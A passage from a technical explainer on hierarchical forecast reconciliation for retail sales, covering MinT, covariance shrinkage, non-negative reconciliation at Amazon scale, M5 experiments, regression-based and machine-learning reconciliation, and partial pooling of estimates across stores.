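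MinT is optimal only if $\mathbf{W}$ is right and the base forecasts are unbiased given the whole history of the hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues call the second condition very strong. It implies that past sales in store B can't improve the forecast for store A, yet most base forecasts use only the history of their own series. Methods that learn the adjustments from past data don't need this condition.

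### Estimating the error covariances

The obvious estimate of $\mathbf{W}$ averages the products of past errors. If $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_t$ lists the errors of all series on day $t$,

$$
\hat{\mathbf{W}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{\mathbf{e}}_t\hat{\mathbf{e}}_t' .
$$

For the 42,840 series of the M5 data, this matrix has about 918 million distinct entries, and fewer than 2,000 days of errors are available to estimate them. When there are more series than days, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the MinT formula fails. Analysts therefore simplify $\mathbf{W}$. Nixtla's *Reconciliation Methods*, the documentation of an open-source package from a forecasting software company, offers these settings among others:

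| Setting | Form of $\mathbf{W}$ | Uses past errors |
|---|---|---|
| `ols` | Equal variances, no covariances | No |
| `wls_struct` | Variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series in each sum, no covariances | No |
| `wls_var` | Each series' own error variance, no covariances | Yes |
| `mint_shrink` | Own variances, with covariances pulled toward zero | Yes |
| `mint_cov` | The full estimate above | Yes |

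`wls_struct` sets the error variance of the M5 company total to 30,490 times that of one product in one store. This ratio would be correct if the bottom-level errors were independent and had equal variance, and the total's error were their sum. Shared shocks such as heatwaves make the errors of large aggregates bigger than this ratio implies.

Shrinkage is a compromise between using all the covariances and using none:

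$$
\hat{\mathbf{W}}_{\text{shrink}} = \lambda\hat{\mathbf{D}} + (1-\lambda)\hat{\mathbf{W}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,
$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{D}}$ contains only the variances from $\hat{\mathbf{W}}$. With $\lambda = 0.75$, an estimated correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.1, while the variances stay the same. The result has an inverse whenever $\lambda$ is above zero and no variance is zero. A formula can set $\lambda$ from the data, with more shrinkage when the estimated correlations are noisier.

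Analysts often estimate forecast errors from how well each model fits past sales, because measuring real forecast errors means refitting the model many times. But a flexible model can fit past sales much more closely than it predicts future sales. If the models at one level overfit more than those at another, reconciliation will give their forecasts too much weight.

Products also go on sale at different times, so some series are short. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) proposes versions of MinT for very short series and for series of unequal length. In most of its simulated cases, exponential smoothing and ARIMA gave much better base forecasts than the alternative model, and the new versions often did better with those forecasts. The paper recommends testing the reconciliation methods on past data when the series are long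 enough, because their ranking changes with the data and the forecasting model.

### What the geometry guarantees

A forecast for three series is a point in three-dimensional space. The coherent forecasts form a flat plane in that space, where the total equals A plus B, and actual sales always lie on this plane. The base forecast usually lies off it. Least-squares reconciliation drops a perpendicular from the base forecast to the plane, so the base forecast, the reconciled forecast and actual sales form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem,

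$$
\|\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{y} - \tilde{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 + \|\tilde{\mathbf{y}} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 .
$$

The total squared error therefore falls by the squared size of the adjustment, whatever sales turn out to be. With base forecasts of 100, 50 and 40, each forecast moves by 3.33, so the squared error falls by 33.3.

Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Forecast reconciliation*. Projecting forecasts onto the set of coherent forecasts improves accuracy for a class of error measures based on a generalized distance, and MinT minimizes the expected error for the same class.

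The guarantee doesn't apply to each series individually. Suppose actual sales are 90 in total, 50 at one store and 40 at the other, so that both store forecasts were exactly right. The sum of squared errors falls from 100 to 66.7 because the error in the total falls from 10 to 6.67, but each store forecast is now off by 3.33. Other measures can get worse too, such as the sum of absolute errors, which rises from 10 to 13.3 here. The guarantee also doesn't cover the M5's weighted RMSSE, because it takes a square root for each series before averaging.

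MinT never increases the squared error weighted by $\mathbf{W}^{-1}$, but it can increase the ordinary squared error. Suppose sales are 100, 55 and 45. The base forecasts have a total squared error of 50, and the MinT forecasts of 94, 52 and 42 have a total of 54. The weighted error still falls, from 12.5 to 7.5. MinT's advantage in ordinary squared error holds on average over many days and requires the right $\mathbf{W}$.

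Large series also dominate unweighted squared error. An error of 1,000 units in the company total counts as much as an error of 5.7 units in each of the M5's 30,490 product-store series. A method can therefore meet the guarantee almost entirely by improving the forecast of the total, while making many product forecasts worse.

On the three simulated products from *Forecasting hierarchies*, reconciliation nonetheless did well at the product level, even in absolute error:

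| Average absolute error | Product with trend | Product with season | Product with neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 178 | 65 | 122 | 340 |
| Top-down | 203 | 150 | 168 | 206 |
| Reconciled | 130 | 43 | 104 | 220 |

The reconciled forecasts were more accurate than both simpler methods for every product. Reconciliation used the flat forecast of the total to lower the product forecast whose trend was too steep, while keeping the seasonal pattern from the product models. Top-down forecasting was still slightly better for the total. The chapter reports that reconciliation often improves accuracy, although this example covers only one simulated year.

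### When forecasts should not add up

The guarantee covers squared error, but retailers often use other measures. The forecasts with the lowest absolute error are medians, and the medians for individual products or stores generally don't sum to the median of their total. Kolassa argues in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* that percentage errors also conflict with coherence.

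Reconciliation can make store forecasts look worse to a company that judges them on absolute error. If ten independent stores each sell an average of half a unit a day, an analyst who minimizes absolute error forecasts zero for every store and five for the total. Least-squares reconciliation divides the gap of five between the total and the sum of the store forecasts equally among the eleven series, giving 0.45 for each store and 4.55 for the total. The expected absolute error for each store rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while its expected squared error falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

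Percentage errors create an even larger conflict, because they penalize a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low. Suppose a store sells 50, 100 or 150 units with equal probability. A forecast of 100 has a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 44%, while a forecast of 50 has the lowest possible MAPE, 39%. For two independent stores like this, the forecast of combined sales with the lowest MAPE is 200, but the best store forecasts add up to only 100. According to *Forecasting hierarchies*, a bonus for low MAPEs therefore gives the wrong incentive to employees who must produce coherent forecasts.

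Some forecasts, including those that set safety stock, shouldn't add up across levels. If a store sells one unit a day on average and its sales follow a Poisson distribution, two units are enough on at least 90% of days. Ten such stores need 20 units between them. If sales in the stores are independent, a warehouse that supplies all ten needs only 14 for the same level of service, because high sales in one store often coincide with low sales in another. Forcing the warehouse figure up to 20 would waste stock. Making whole distributions agree across levels requires a different definition of coherence.

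Coherence is also unnecessary if nobody uses the forecasts at other levels. A store manager who orders bread each morning needs a good forecast for bread, whether or not it agrees with the finance department's. Reconciliation might still improve the bread forecast, but the analyst has to test this because the geometric guarantee applies only to the hierarchy as a whole.

### Scale and negative forecasts

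Equal weights work badly when series differ in size. Suppose the base forecasts are 90 for the total, 98 for store A and 2 for store B, so the store forecasts add up to 10 more than the total. Least-squares reconciliation raises the total by 3.33 and lowers each store by 3.33, which leaves store B with a forecast of −1.33 units.

*Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of demand forecasts at Amazon, uses weights that depend on the size of each forecast. One option treats the error variance of a series as proportional to its forecast. The total then rises by 4.74, and both stores fall by 5.3%, store A to 92.84 and store B to 1.89. Another option treats the error variance as proportional to the square of the forecast, so that changes are measured as percentages. Store B then stays at 2.00, and nearly all of the adjustment is to store A and the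 total.

Wang and colleagues prove that, when variances are proportional to the forecasts, reconciliation keeps positive forecasts positive in a hierarchy with two levels. Forecasts can become negative when sums overlap, as in their counterexample, where two totals share one component and each has another of its own. The forecasts are 1 for each total, 5 for each total's own component and 1 for the shared component. Because each total's forecast is below the sum of its components' forecasts, reconciliation lowers the shared component's forecast to −0.25.

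Setting negative forecasts to zero is simple, but the forecasts may then no longer add up. If store B's −1.33 becomes zero, the stores sum to 94.67 while the total stays at 93.33. The analyst can replace the total with the new sum, but the result is generally no longer the closest coherent forecast.

The exact solution minimizes the same distance while keeping every forecast at zero or above. No single formula gives this solution, so software has to search for it. The R function that Wickramasuriya documents in *MinT* uses block principal pivoting, which guesses which forecasts should be zero, solves for the rest and revises the guess. Nixtla's package uses quadratic programming, a general technique for minimizing squared distances under such conditions.

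### Billions of forecasts at Amazon

Reconciliation was long impractical for large retailers. *Forecasting hierarchies* calls large crossed hierarchies intractable in general, and suggests this is why few M5 teams used the method. The size of the matrices was the obstacle, because the least-squares formula requires inverting $\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{S}$, which has a row for every bottom-level series. Hyndman and colleagues had already suggested storing only the nonzero entries and solving the equations with an approximate iterative method.

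The form with adding-up rules helps when there are far fewer rules than series. If $\mathbf{W}$ contains only variances, the only large matrix to invert is $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{A}'$, which has one row per rule. Wang and colleagues used this form to reconcile 4,185,173,500 forecasts under 47,213 rules.

The forecasts came from separate teams at Amazon and covered 18 months. Most were weekly forecasts for individual products. Others were daily forecasts for product groups, such as all paper towels, and for sort types, which classify items by how warehouses sort them. The rest were monthly forecasts for sort types and for broad product families. Because the rules linked days, weeks and months as well as product categories, the researchers couldn't split the problem into smaller ones. They ran it on a cloud computer with 8 terabytes of memory.

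They compared three ways to calculate the result:

- The closed-form solution ignores the condition that forecasts can't be negative.
- Alternating projections set negative forecasts to zero, then restore coherence, and repeat. This can end at coherent, non-negative forecasts that are not the closest ones.
- Dykstra's algorithm repeats the same two steps, but carries forward the correction made at each step, which guarantees that it converges to the closest forecasts.

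| Method | Run time | Size of the remaining negative forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 17.2 minutes | 5,438,210 |
| Alternating projections | 388.1 minutes | 9,650 |
| Dykstra's algorithm | 489.3 minutes | 9,650 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared negative forecasts. The same measure over all the forecasts is around $10^{10}$. Removing most of the negative values took over six hours of computing. On a smaller problem with 106,408 forecasts, both iterative methods took about five seconds. A third method, the alternating direction method of multipliers, took 11.6 seconds, and a standard optimization package took 218 seconds.

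Wang and colleagues set the weights by judgment. They weighted each forecast by one over its square, multiplied by 1 for weekly product forecasts, 1,000 for daily forecasts and 50,000 for monthly forecasts. Accuracy depended heavily on these choices. In one of the two product segments for which they report errors, the MAPEs of the aggregate forecasts ranged from 0.0003 for the monthly sort-type forecasts to 0.0120 for the product-family and product-group forecasts. The reconciled forecasts had a MAPE of 0.0082, much worse than the best input forecasts. Giving the sort-type forecasts five to ten times more weight reduced this to 0.0028. But the researchers chose the new weights after seeing which forecasts had been accurate, and reported the improvement on the same segments, so the result doesn't show that the new weights would work for another period.

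Wang and colleagues also prove that the simpler methods are extreme cases of reconciliation. They give each series a weight of $M^{H}/\hat{y}$, where $H$ is its height above the bottom of the hierarchy and $M$ is a constant. As $M$ grows, changes to the top-level forecasts are penalized more heavily. In the limit, those forecasts stay fixed and are split in proportion to the base forecasts below them. For the stores with forecasts of 98 and 2 and a total of 90, this gives 88.2 and 1.8, the same result as the top-down method that uses forecasts as shares. Making the weights grow toward the bottom instead gives bottom-up forecasting.

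The proof covers hierarchies in which each series belongs to only one larger sum. The bottom-up case also requires that each sum split in only one way. The M5's crossed trees don't meet these conditions. For hierarchies that do, an analyst can treat the choice between bottom-up and top-down as a matter of degree and choose the weights that forecast best on past data.

### All 42,840 series of the M5

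Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, reconciled forecasts for every M5 series on a single computer. The researchers work at Nixtla, which develops the software they tested. They made base forecasts at all twelve levels with automatic exponential smoothing and with LightGBM, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They deliberately left LightGBM untuned, so its results are weak evidence of how well it can do. They then reconciled each set of forecasts with a version of MinT that used each series' error variance but no covariances, and tested the forecasts on one 28-day period.

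The base forecasts were far from coherent. The largest violation of an adding-up rule was 1,051 units for exponential smoothing and 18,071 for LightGBM. The table gives the MASE before and after reconciliation, with errors divided here by those of a forecast that repeats sales from the same weekday a week earlier:

| Forecasts | Exponential smoothing, all series | LightGBM, all series | Exponential smoothing, company total | LightGBM, company total |
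|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.031 | 1.476 | 0.653 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 1.653 | 0.677 | 1.723 |
| MinT, variances only | 1.033 | 1.321 | 0.672 | 0.605 |

With exponential smoothing, reconciliation made almost no difference to accuracy on average, and both methods made the forecast of the company total slightly worse. Reconciling would make the retailer's forecasts agree across levels with very little downside, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. The averages count every series equally, so the 154 series that aren't for individual products hardly affect them. MASE measures absolute error, which reconciliation isn't designed to reduce.

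With LightGBM, the choice of method mattered much more. Bottom-up forecasting improved the company total but raised the average MASE for departments from 1.149 to 5.694, as errors in the product forecasts accumulated. MinT improved every reported level. It scored 0.605 on the company total, far better than the direct forecast or the sum of the product forecasts. The base forecasts for intermediate levels, such as departments, were probably more accurate than both, and MinT gave them weight. The score for the total comes from one series over four weeks, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

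In a related test on the M5 data, Sprangers and colleagues set negative product-store forecasts to zero before adding them up, without reconciling them. This changed the weighted RMSSE only slightly, from 0.673 to 0.670 for exponential smoothing and from 1.888 to 1.885 for a neural network whose forecasts were negative 12% to 17% of the time.

Memory was a tighter limit than time. Reconciliation with MinT took about three minutes for each set of forecasts, but used up to 43.6 of the computer's 48 gibibytes. Storing every entry of the summing matrix, including the zeros, would alone take 9.7 gibibytes. The shrinkage version of MinT, which does use covariances, ran out of memory, and the operating system stopped it. The Amazon run also used weights for individual series only. Covariances can completely change the reconciled forecasts even in a company with two stores, but neither study tests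 whether they would improve forecasts for a whole retailer.

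## Whether the gain comes from adding up or from shared information

Reconciliation makes forecasts add up, and it also uses information from the others to change each one. When least-squares reconciliation adjusts the forecast for store A, for example, the size of the change depends on the forecasts for store B and for the total. If the new forecast is more accurate, either effect could be responsible. The difference matters to a retailer because there are other ways to share information between series, such as training a single model on all of them, that don't require a separate forecast at every level.

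### Why forecasts disagree

Nguyen and colleagues argue that researchers have credited the gain to the adding-up constraint using evidence that can't separate its effect from that of shared information. They start from the premise that forecasters who used the same information perfectly would never disagree, since expected sales always add up.

But most studies give each model only its own series' history, which is enough to make the forecasts disagree even when every model is fitted perfectly. Suppose a cold spell cuts sales at store B on Monday and reaches store A on Tuesday. A model that uses only store A's past sales will miss it. The forecast for total sales will reflect part of Monday's drop, so the store forecasts will not add up to it, and the gap will contain some information about the weather.

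MinT's derivation assumes that base forecasts are unbiased given the history of the whole hierarchy. If they were, all the gain from reconciliation would come from the constraint that forecasts add up. Forecasts that each use only one series almost never meet this condition, so some of the measured gain may come from information that reconciliation carries from one forecast to another. If so, it should also be possible to improve forecasts that already add up, which MinT always leaves unchanged.

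### Learning the adjustment by regression

Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that combines information directly. The analyst collects past days for which both the base forecasts and the actual sales are available, then regresses the actual sales of each series on the base forecasts of all series. For the company with two stores, the new forecast for store A is

$$
\tilde{y}_A = c + \beta_1\hat{y}_{\text{Total}} + \beta_2\hat{y}_A + \beta_3\hat{y}_B ,
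$$

and store B and the total get equations of the same form with their own coefficients.

Base forecasts are nearly redundant, since the forecast of the total is close to the sum of the store forecasts, and ordinary regression gives erratic coefficients in such cases. The method therefore uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Let $\mathbf{X}$ contain the past base forecasts, with one row per day and one column per series, and let $\mathbf{y}_A$ contain store A's actual sales on those days. The coefficients are

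$$
\boldsymbol{\beta}_A = (\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X} + \nu\mathbf{D})^{-1}\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{y}_A ,
$$

where $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty and the diagonal matrix $\mathbf{D}$ adjusts it for the different sizes of the series.

These equations don't mention the adding-up rule, yet the new forecasts follow it. Everything to the left of $\mathbf{y}_A$ is the same for every series, and actual sales add up on every past day, so

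$$
\boldsymbol{\beta}_{\text{Total}} = (\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X} + \nu\mathbf{D})^{-1}\mathbf{X}'(\mathbf{y}_A + \mathbf{y}_B) = \boldsymbol{\beta}_A + \boldsymbol{\beta}_B .
$$

The coefficients add up, so the forecasts do too, whatever base forecasts the analyst uses. This still holds with an intercept, because average sales also add up. But the proof requires every regression to use the same days, the same predictors and the same $\nu$. If the analyst tuned the penalty separately for each series, the forecasts would no longer add up.

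MinT can also be written as a regression, which makes the two methods easy to compare. With the full estimated covariance matrix, MinT predicts the errors of the bottom-level forecasts from the gaps between each higher-level forecast and the sum of the forecasts below it:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_{\text{MinT}} = \hat{\mathbf{b}} + \boldsymbol{\Psi}'(\hat{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{b}}),
\qquad
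\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{b}} + \boldsymbol{\Phi}'\hat{\mathbf{y}} .
$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ contains the bottom-level forecasts, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the forecasts above them, and $\mathbf{C}$ the rows of the summing matrix that add up the bottom level. $\boldsymbol{\Psi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Phi}$ contain regression coefficients. If the forecasts are 100 for the total, 50 for store A and 40 for store B, the total is 10 more than the sum of the stores. The same is true if they are 60, 10 and 40. MinT changes store A's forecast by the same number of units in both cases. The new method can change it by different amounts, because it uses the forecasts themselves.

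### Two simulations

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on the two simulated stores from their example of unbiased top-down forecasting, in which both stores follow one drifting level of demand plus their own noise. They used the true parameters, so estimation errors don't affect the results. In one simulation, each base forecast is the best possible forecast from that series' own past, but the store forecasts still don't add up to the forecast for the total. The stores' noise partly cancels in the total, so the total's forecast puts a weight of 0.36 on the latest day's sales, compared with 0.27 for each store.

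In the other simulation, the forecast for store B includes tomorrow's level of common demand, which no sales history contains. A retail equivalent would be one planning team that knows the date of a national advertising campaign. The table gives the sum of the three mean squared errors over 10,000 forecasts:

| Method | Each forecast uses its own history | Store B's forecast has outside information |
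|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Least squares | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Regression on all forecasts | 8.484 | 3.952 |

When each forecast uses its own history, the regression gains only 1.3%, though that is almost four times as much as MinT gains. The stores are identical apart from their noise, so the history of the total contains everything useful about common demand, and the best forecast for each store is half the forecast of the total. The regression can learn this split. MinT cannot, because it has to leave forecasts that already add up unchanged, and a fixed split would change them. Forecasts based on the full history would score about 8.49 in this symmetrical case, so the regression has nothing left to gain, although Nguyen and colleagues write that even their method falls short of what such forecasts would achieve.

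With outside information, the lowest achievable score is 4, the variance of the unpredictable noise, and the regression reaches it, apart from simulation error. MinT achieves about 90% of the regression's improvement even though it uses only the gap. Its weights are based on past errors, which show that the store B forecast is usually right when the three forecasts disagree. Least squares ignores past errors and improves the score by only 3%. In this simulation, using past errors to weight the forecasts improves the score far more than switching from MinT to the regression.

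### Australian travel, level by level

The researchers then used the Australian travel data, where adding up regional forecasts had predicted the national total poorly. The hierarchy has 112 monthly series: the country, 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. They made base forecasts with ARIMA and exponential smoothing from a moving window of 120 months. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error from the base forecasts, averaged over horizons of one to twelve months. Negative numbers are improvements. MinT uses the shrinkage estimate of the covariances, and "regression" is the ridge version with an intercept and unscaled data.

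| Level | ARIMA: least squares | ARIMA: MinT | ARIMA: regression | Smoothing: least squares | Smoothing: MinT | Smoothing: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | +0.7 | +16.1 | −6.3 | −0.4 | +10.4 | −7.0 |
| States | −4.5 | +0.4 | −11.5 | −0.2 | +2.3 | −6.6 |
| Zones | −6.8 | −7.2 | −15.1 | −3.5 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| Regions | −4.8 | −5.7 | −14.1 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −7.1 |
| All series | −2.4 | +6.0 | −9.9 | −1.1 | +4.8 | −7.0 |

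The regression improved the forecasts at every level, while MinT made the national forecast clearly worse. This ridge version had the best overall average of the six versions with an intercept, so the table somewhat overstates the method's gains. The other five also improved on the base forecasts on average, by 1% to 8% with ARIMA and by 5% to 6% with exponential smoothing. Without a penalty, the mean squared error over all series was more than four times that of the ARIMA forecasts and almost 29 times that of the exponential smoothing forecasts.

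Ridge regression, which keeps every forecast, usually beat a version that drops some of them. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that each forecast contains a weak signal about all the others. But some of the gain may not come from sharing, because a regression with an intercept also corrects forecasts that are too high on average or that swing too much. Regressing each series on its own forecast alone would make the same correction. The study doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show how much of the 7% to 10% gain comes from other series.

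### What the constraint contributes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, show that adding up and sharing information are closely connected in MinT itself. They rewrite it as a weighted average of several forecasts of the same series. Suppose stores A and B sell two products each, and the base forecasts are 100 for the total, 55 for A, 42 for B, 30 for A1, 22 for A2, 25 for B1 and 20 for B2. The adding-up rules give four forecasts for A1:

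- its own forecast, 30
- store A minus A2, which is 33
- the total minus the other three products, also 33
- the total minus store B and A2, which is 36

Li and colleagues prove that averaging such candidates with the weights that minimize expected squared error, then adding up the results, gives exactly the MinT forecasts. The weights for each product sum to one, and the analyst can find them one product at a time. Describing the forecasts as averages also makes it easier to explain to a store manager why the company total changed the forecast for bottled water.

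In this form, the constraint turns a forecast of the total into another forecast of A1, and the accuracy comes from averaging forecasts with different errors. MinT's gain therefore can't be cleanly attributed to either adding up or shared information. The constraint has the advantage that it is exactly true and doesn't have to be estimated from data. A regression on all forecasts has to estimate from past sales how the total relates to each store, so its advantage depends on having enough history.

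Li and colleagues also tried adding a penalty that pulls the weights toward a simple average, and a covariance estimate that assumes all errors share one component, such as a heatwave might cause across stores. On 23 series of Australian electricity generation, the best version reduced the root mean squared error of the base forecasts by 4.4%, compared with 4.2% for MinT with shrinkage. On 63 unemployment series, the best version reduced it by 10.1%, compared with 0.4% for MinT and 7.6% for least squares. They tested more than a dozen versions, and the best one on a test set tends to look somewhat better than it would on new data. Every reconciliation method made the forecast of total unemployment worse.

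### Thousands of series and short histories

The tourism regression had 112 predictors and 120 months of data. With the M5 hierarchy, it would have 42,840 predictors and fewer than 2,000 days of data, or more than 21 predictors per day. Ridge regression can still be fitted, but it may need a penalty so strong that it removes most of the useful detail.

New products are also a problem, because the coherence proof requires every regression to be fitted to the same days. For a product that went on sale 100 days ago, an analyst would naturally use only those 100 days. Filling the earlier days with zeros keeps the proof intact but pulls the regression's sales estimates toward zero. The method is much better suited to the 154 M5 series that aggregate over products, which have long histories and few gaps, but another method would then have to supply the product forecasts.

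Machine-learning reconciliation relaxes the requirement that every series use the same predictors. Spiliotis and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020). Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, describe FoRecoML, a software package that implements it in three steps:

1. The analyst makes base forecasts for every series over a validation period that the forecasting models haven't seen.
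2. For each bottom-level series, a model such as a random forest, XGBoost or LightGBM learns to predict actual sales from those base forecasts.
3. The analyst applies the models to new base forecasts and adds up the results.

Decision trees can learn that a forecast of the total matters only above a certain value, which a linear formula can't express. The coherence proof doesn't cover trees, so the method models only the bottom level and sums those forecasts to get the rest. Each model can then use its own predictors. One option in FoRecoML restricts them to the series itself and the sums that contain it, which gives 12 predictors instead of 42,840 for an M5 product in one store.

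The validation period takes a lot of computation, though. In their Italian electricity example, Girolimetto and colleagues moved a one-year training window forward 179 times to collect enough genuine forecasts. Doing the same for the M5 would take about 7.7 million rounds of fitting and forecasting.

Flexible models also need more data than linear ones. *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (2024) extends machine-learning reconciliation to hierarchies that add up across time as well as across series. Each model can then draw on base forecasts for several time intervals, such as days and weeks, which further increases the number of possible predictors. Girolimetto and colleagues illustrate their software with tourism and electricity data, so their examples don't show how well it would work on retail sales.

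### A learned correction at Walmart

Rohan's *Hierarchical Demand Forecasting at Walmart* tested learned weights on weekly sales from 2010 to 2012 for about 3,300 store-department pairs in 45 stores. One boosted-tree model, trained on all pairs together, made the base forecasts. The learned method then fitted a ridge regression for each pair, using only that pair's forecast, and added up the results. Rohan calls this empirical risk minimisation, a general term for choosing weights that minimise past errors, but Ben Taieb and Koo's 2019 method of that name learns from the forecasts of all series.

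The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars over the last 12 weeks:

| Method | Store-department | Store | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 2,987 | 57,176 | 999,798 |
| Top-down | 4,848 | 94,406 | 1,002,698 |
| Store forecasts split by past shares | 4,498 | 57,294 | 1,002,718 |
| Learned correction, then added up | 3,044 | 55,613 | 932,247 |

Rohan reports that the learned correction was significantly better than bottom-up for departments, but its error there is 1.9% larger. Rohan seems to have misread the sign of the test statistic, taking a negative value to mean "worse" when comparing the split by past shares with bottom-up, but "better" when comparing the learned correction with bottom-up. If negative is read as "worse" in both cases, the test shows that the correction made the department forecasts significantly worse.

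For the chain, however, the correction reduced the error by 6.8% without using information from other series. It probably removed small errors that many departments shared, which hardly matter for one department but accumulate in the total. This evidence is weak because it rests on 12 weekly totals, but it supports the suspicion that part of the tourism gain is simple correction. Rohan didn't test MinT or a regression on all forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether sharing information through reconciliation helps at Walmart.

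### Updating the weights as sales change

Learned weights can go out of date when customers change their habits or a retailer changes its range. Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller (2026), in *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models*, update them with each new observation. Like MinT, their method predicts bottom-level errors from the gaps. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ contains the gaps at time $t$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ the bottom-level errors, the method keeps two running totals and calculates the coefficients from them:

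$$
\mathbf{K}_t = \lambda\mathbf{K}_{t-1} + \mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{x}_t', \qquad
\mathbf{L}_t = \lambda\mathbf{L}_{t-1} + \mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{e}_t', \qquad
\boldsymbol{\theta}_t = (\mathbf{K}_t + q\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{L}_t .
$$

The computer doesn't need to store or reprocess old data. With $\lambda = 0.995$, an observation from 200 periods ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one. The penalty $q$ pulls the corrections toward zero, so a very strong penalty gives bottom-up forecasts.

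The test used three years of hourly heating demand from three areas of Aarhus in Denmark, with forecasts for single hours and for blocks of 6, 12 and 24 hours. With hourly updates, reconciliation reduced the root mean squared error in every area, for every block length and at every horizon. Daily updates were generally less accurate. Each area's hierarchy has seven sums, so the regression needs only seven predictors, whereas the M5 hierarchy has 12,350 sums and gains one observation a day.

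## Pooling information between similar products and stores

Pooling shares information between series while the analyst is estimating the models, whereas reconciliation does so only after every model has made its forecasts. For example, an estimate of how much a promotion raises sales in one store can draw on data from promotions in other stores.

An analyst who needs an estimate for each of many stores has three options. With no pooling, each store's estimate uses only its own data. With full pooling, all stores get the same estimate, calculated from their combined data. With partial pooling, each store's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the group's.

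### The shrinkage weight

In the standard formula for partial pooling, the weight on the store's own result is

$$
w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},
\qquad
\tilde{\theta} = w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\mu .
$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of the store's $n$ observations, $\mu$ is the chain average and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the pooled estimate. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much a store's observations vary around its true value, so $\sigma^2/n$ is the error variance of the store's average. The variance $\tau^2$ measures how much the true values differ between stores. Statisticians call the pull toward the group average shrinkage.

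Suppose a product averaged 1.8 times its normal sales over two promotions at one store, while the average uplift across the chain is 1.3. If $\sigma^2 = 0.16$ and $\tau^2 = 0.02$, the weight on the store's own average is $0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2$, and the pooled estimate is $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.40$. If the store normally sells 100 units, the forecast for its next promotion is 140 units, compared with 180 from the store's own average alone.

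The weight also equals $n/(n + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (Bai and Chu, 2025) traces this form to the credibility formulas of actuaries. Here $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 8, so the store's own average counts as much as the chain's after eight promotions, and four times as much after 32. The formula gives full pooling when $\tau^2$ is zero and approaches no pooling as $\tau^2$ grows.

If the analyst knows the chain average and both variances, the expected squared error over all stores is 0.08 with no pooling, 0.02 with full pooling and 0.016 with partial pooling. Most of the gain here comes from using the chain's data at all, and the exact weight matters much less.

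In practice, the analyst has to estimate $\tau^2$. Observed store averages vary more than the true uplifts because they include noise. If the averages have a variance of 0.10 and noise accounts for 0.08 of it, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is the remaining 0.02. This estimate is unreliable with few stores. It can be zero or less, in which case the method pools fully. Bai and Chu give an approximation for the chance of this happening. In this example, the chance is about a third with ten stores and 8% with a hundred.

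### Seasonal patterns for product groups

Forecasters pooled seasonal patterns decades before retailers trained models on thousands of series. A seasonal index of 1.2 for December means a product sells 20% more in December than in an average month. An index estimated from only two or three Decembers of a single product's sales is very noisy.

In 1974, Dalhart proposed calculating a seasonal index for each product and applying the simple average of those indices to the whole group. In 1989, Withycombe proposed adding up the group's sales and calculating one index from the total, which gives large products more weight. Suppose one product averages 900 units a month with a December index of 1.2, and another averages 100 units with an index of 2.0. Dalhart's group index is 1.60 and Withycombe's is 1.28.

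Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices*, give formulas for the expected squared error of both group and individual patterns. In their simplest model, each season adds a fixed number of units to sales, and random errors are independent between products. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the group pattern is more accurate for product $i$ in season $h$ when

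$$
d_{ih}^2 < \frac{q-1}{qr}\left(\sigma_i^2 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2}\right).
$$

Here $d_{ih}$ is the difference between the product's true seasonal effect and the group average, $m$ is the number of products, $q$ is the number of seasons in a year, and $r$ is the number of years of data. The noise variances are $\sigma_i^2$ for the product and $\sigma_A^2$ for the group total.

Suppose ten products each have monthly sales with a noise standard deviation of 10 units. With three years of data, the group's seasonal pattern is better for a product than its own pattern if the product's true seasonal effect is within 5.2 units of the group average. With ten years of data, the limit falls to 2.9 units because the product's own pattern is more reliable.

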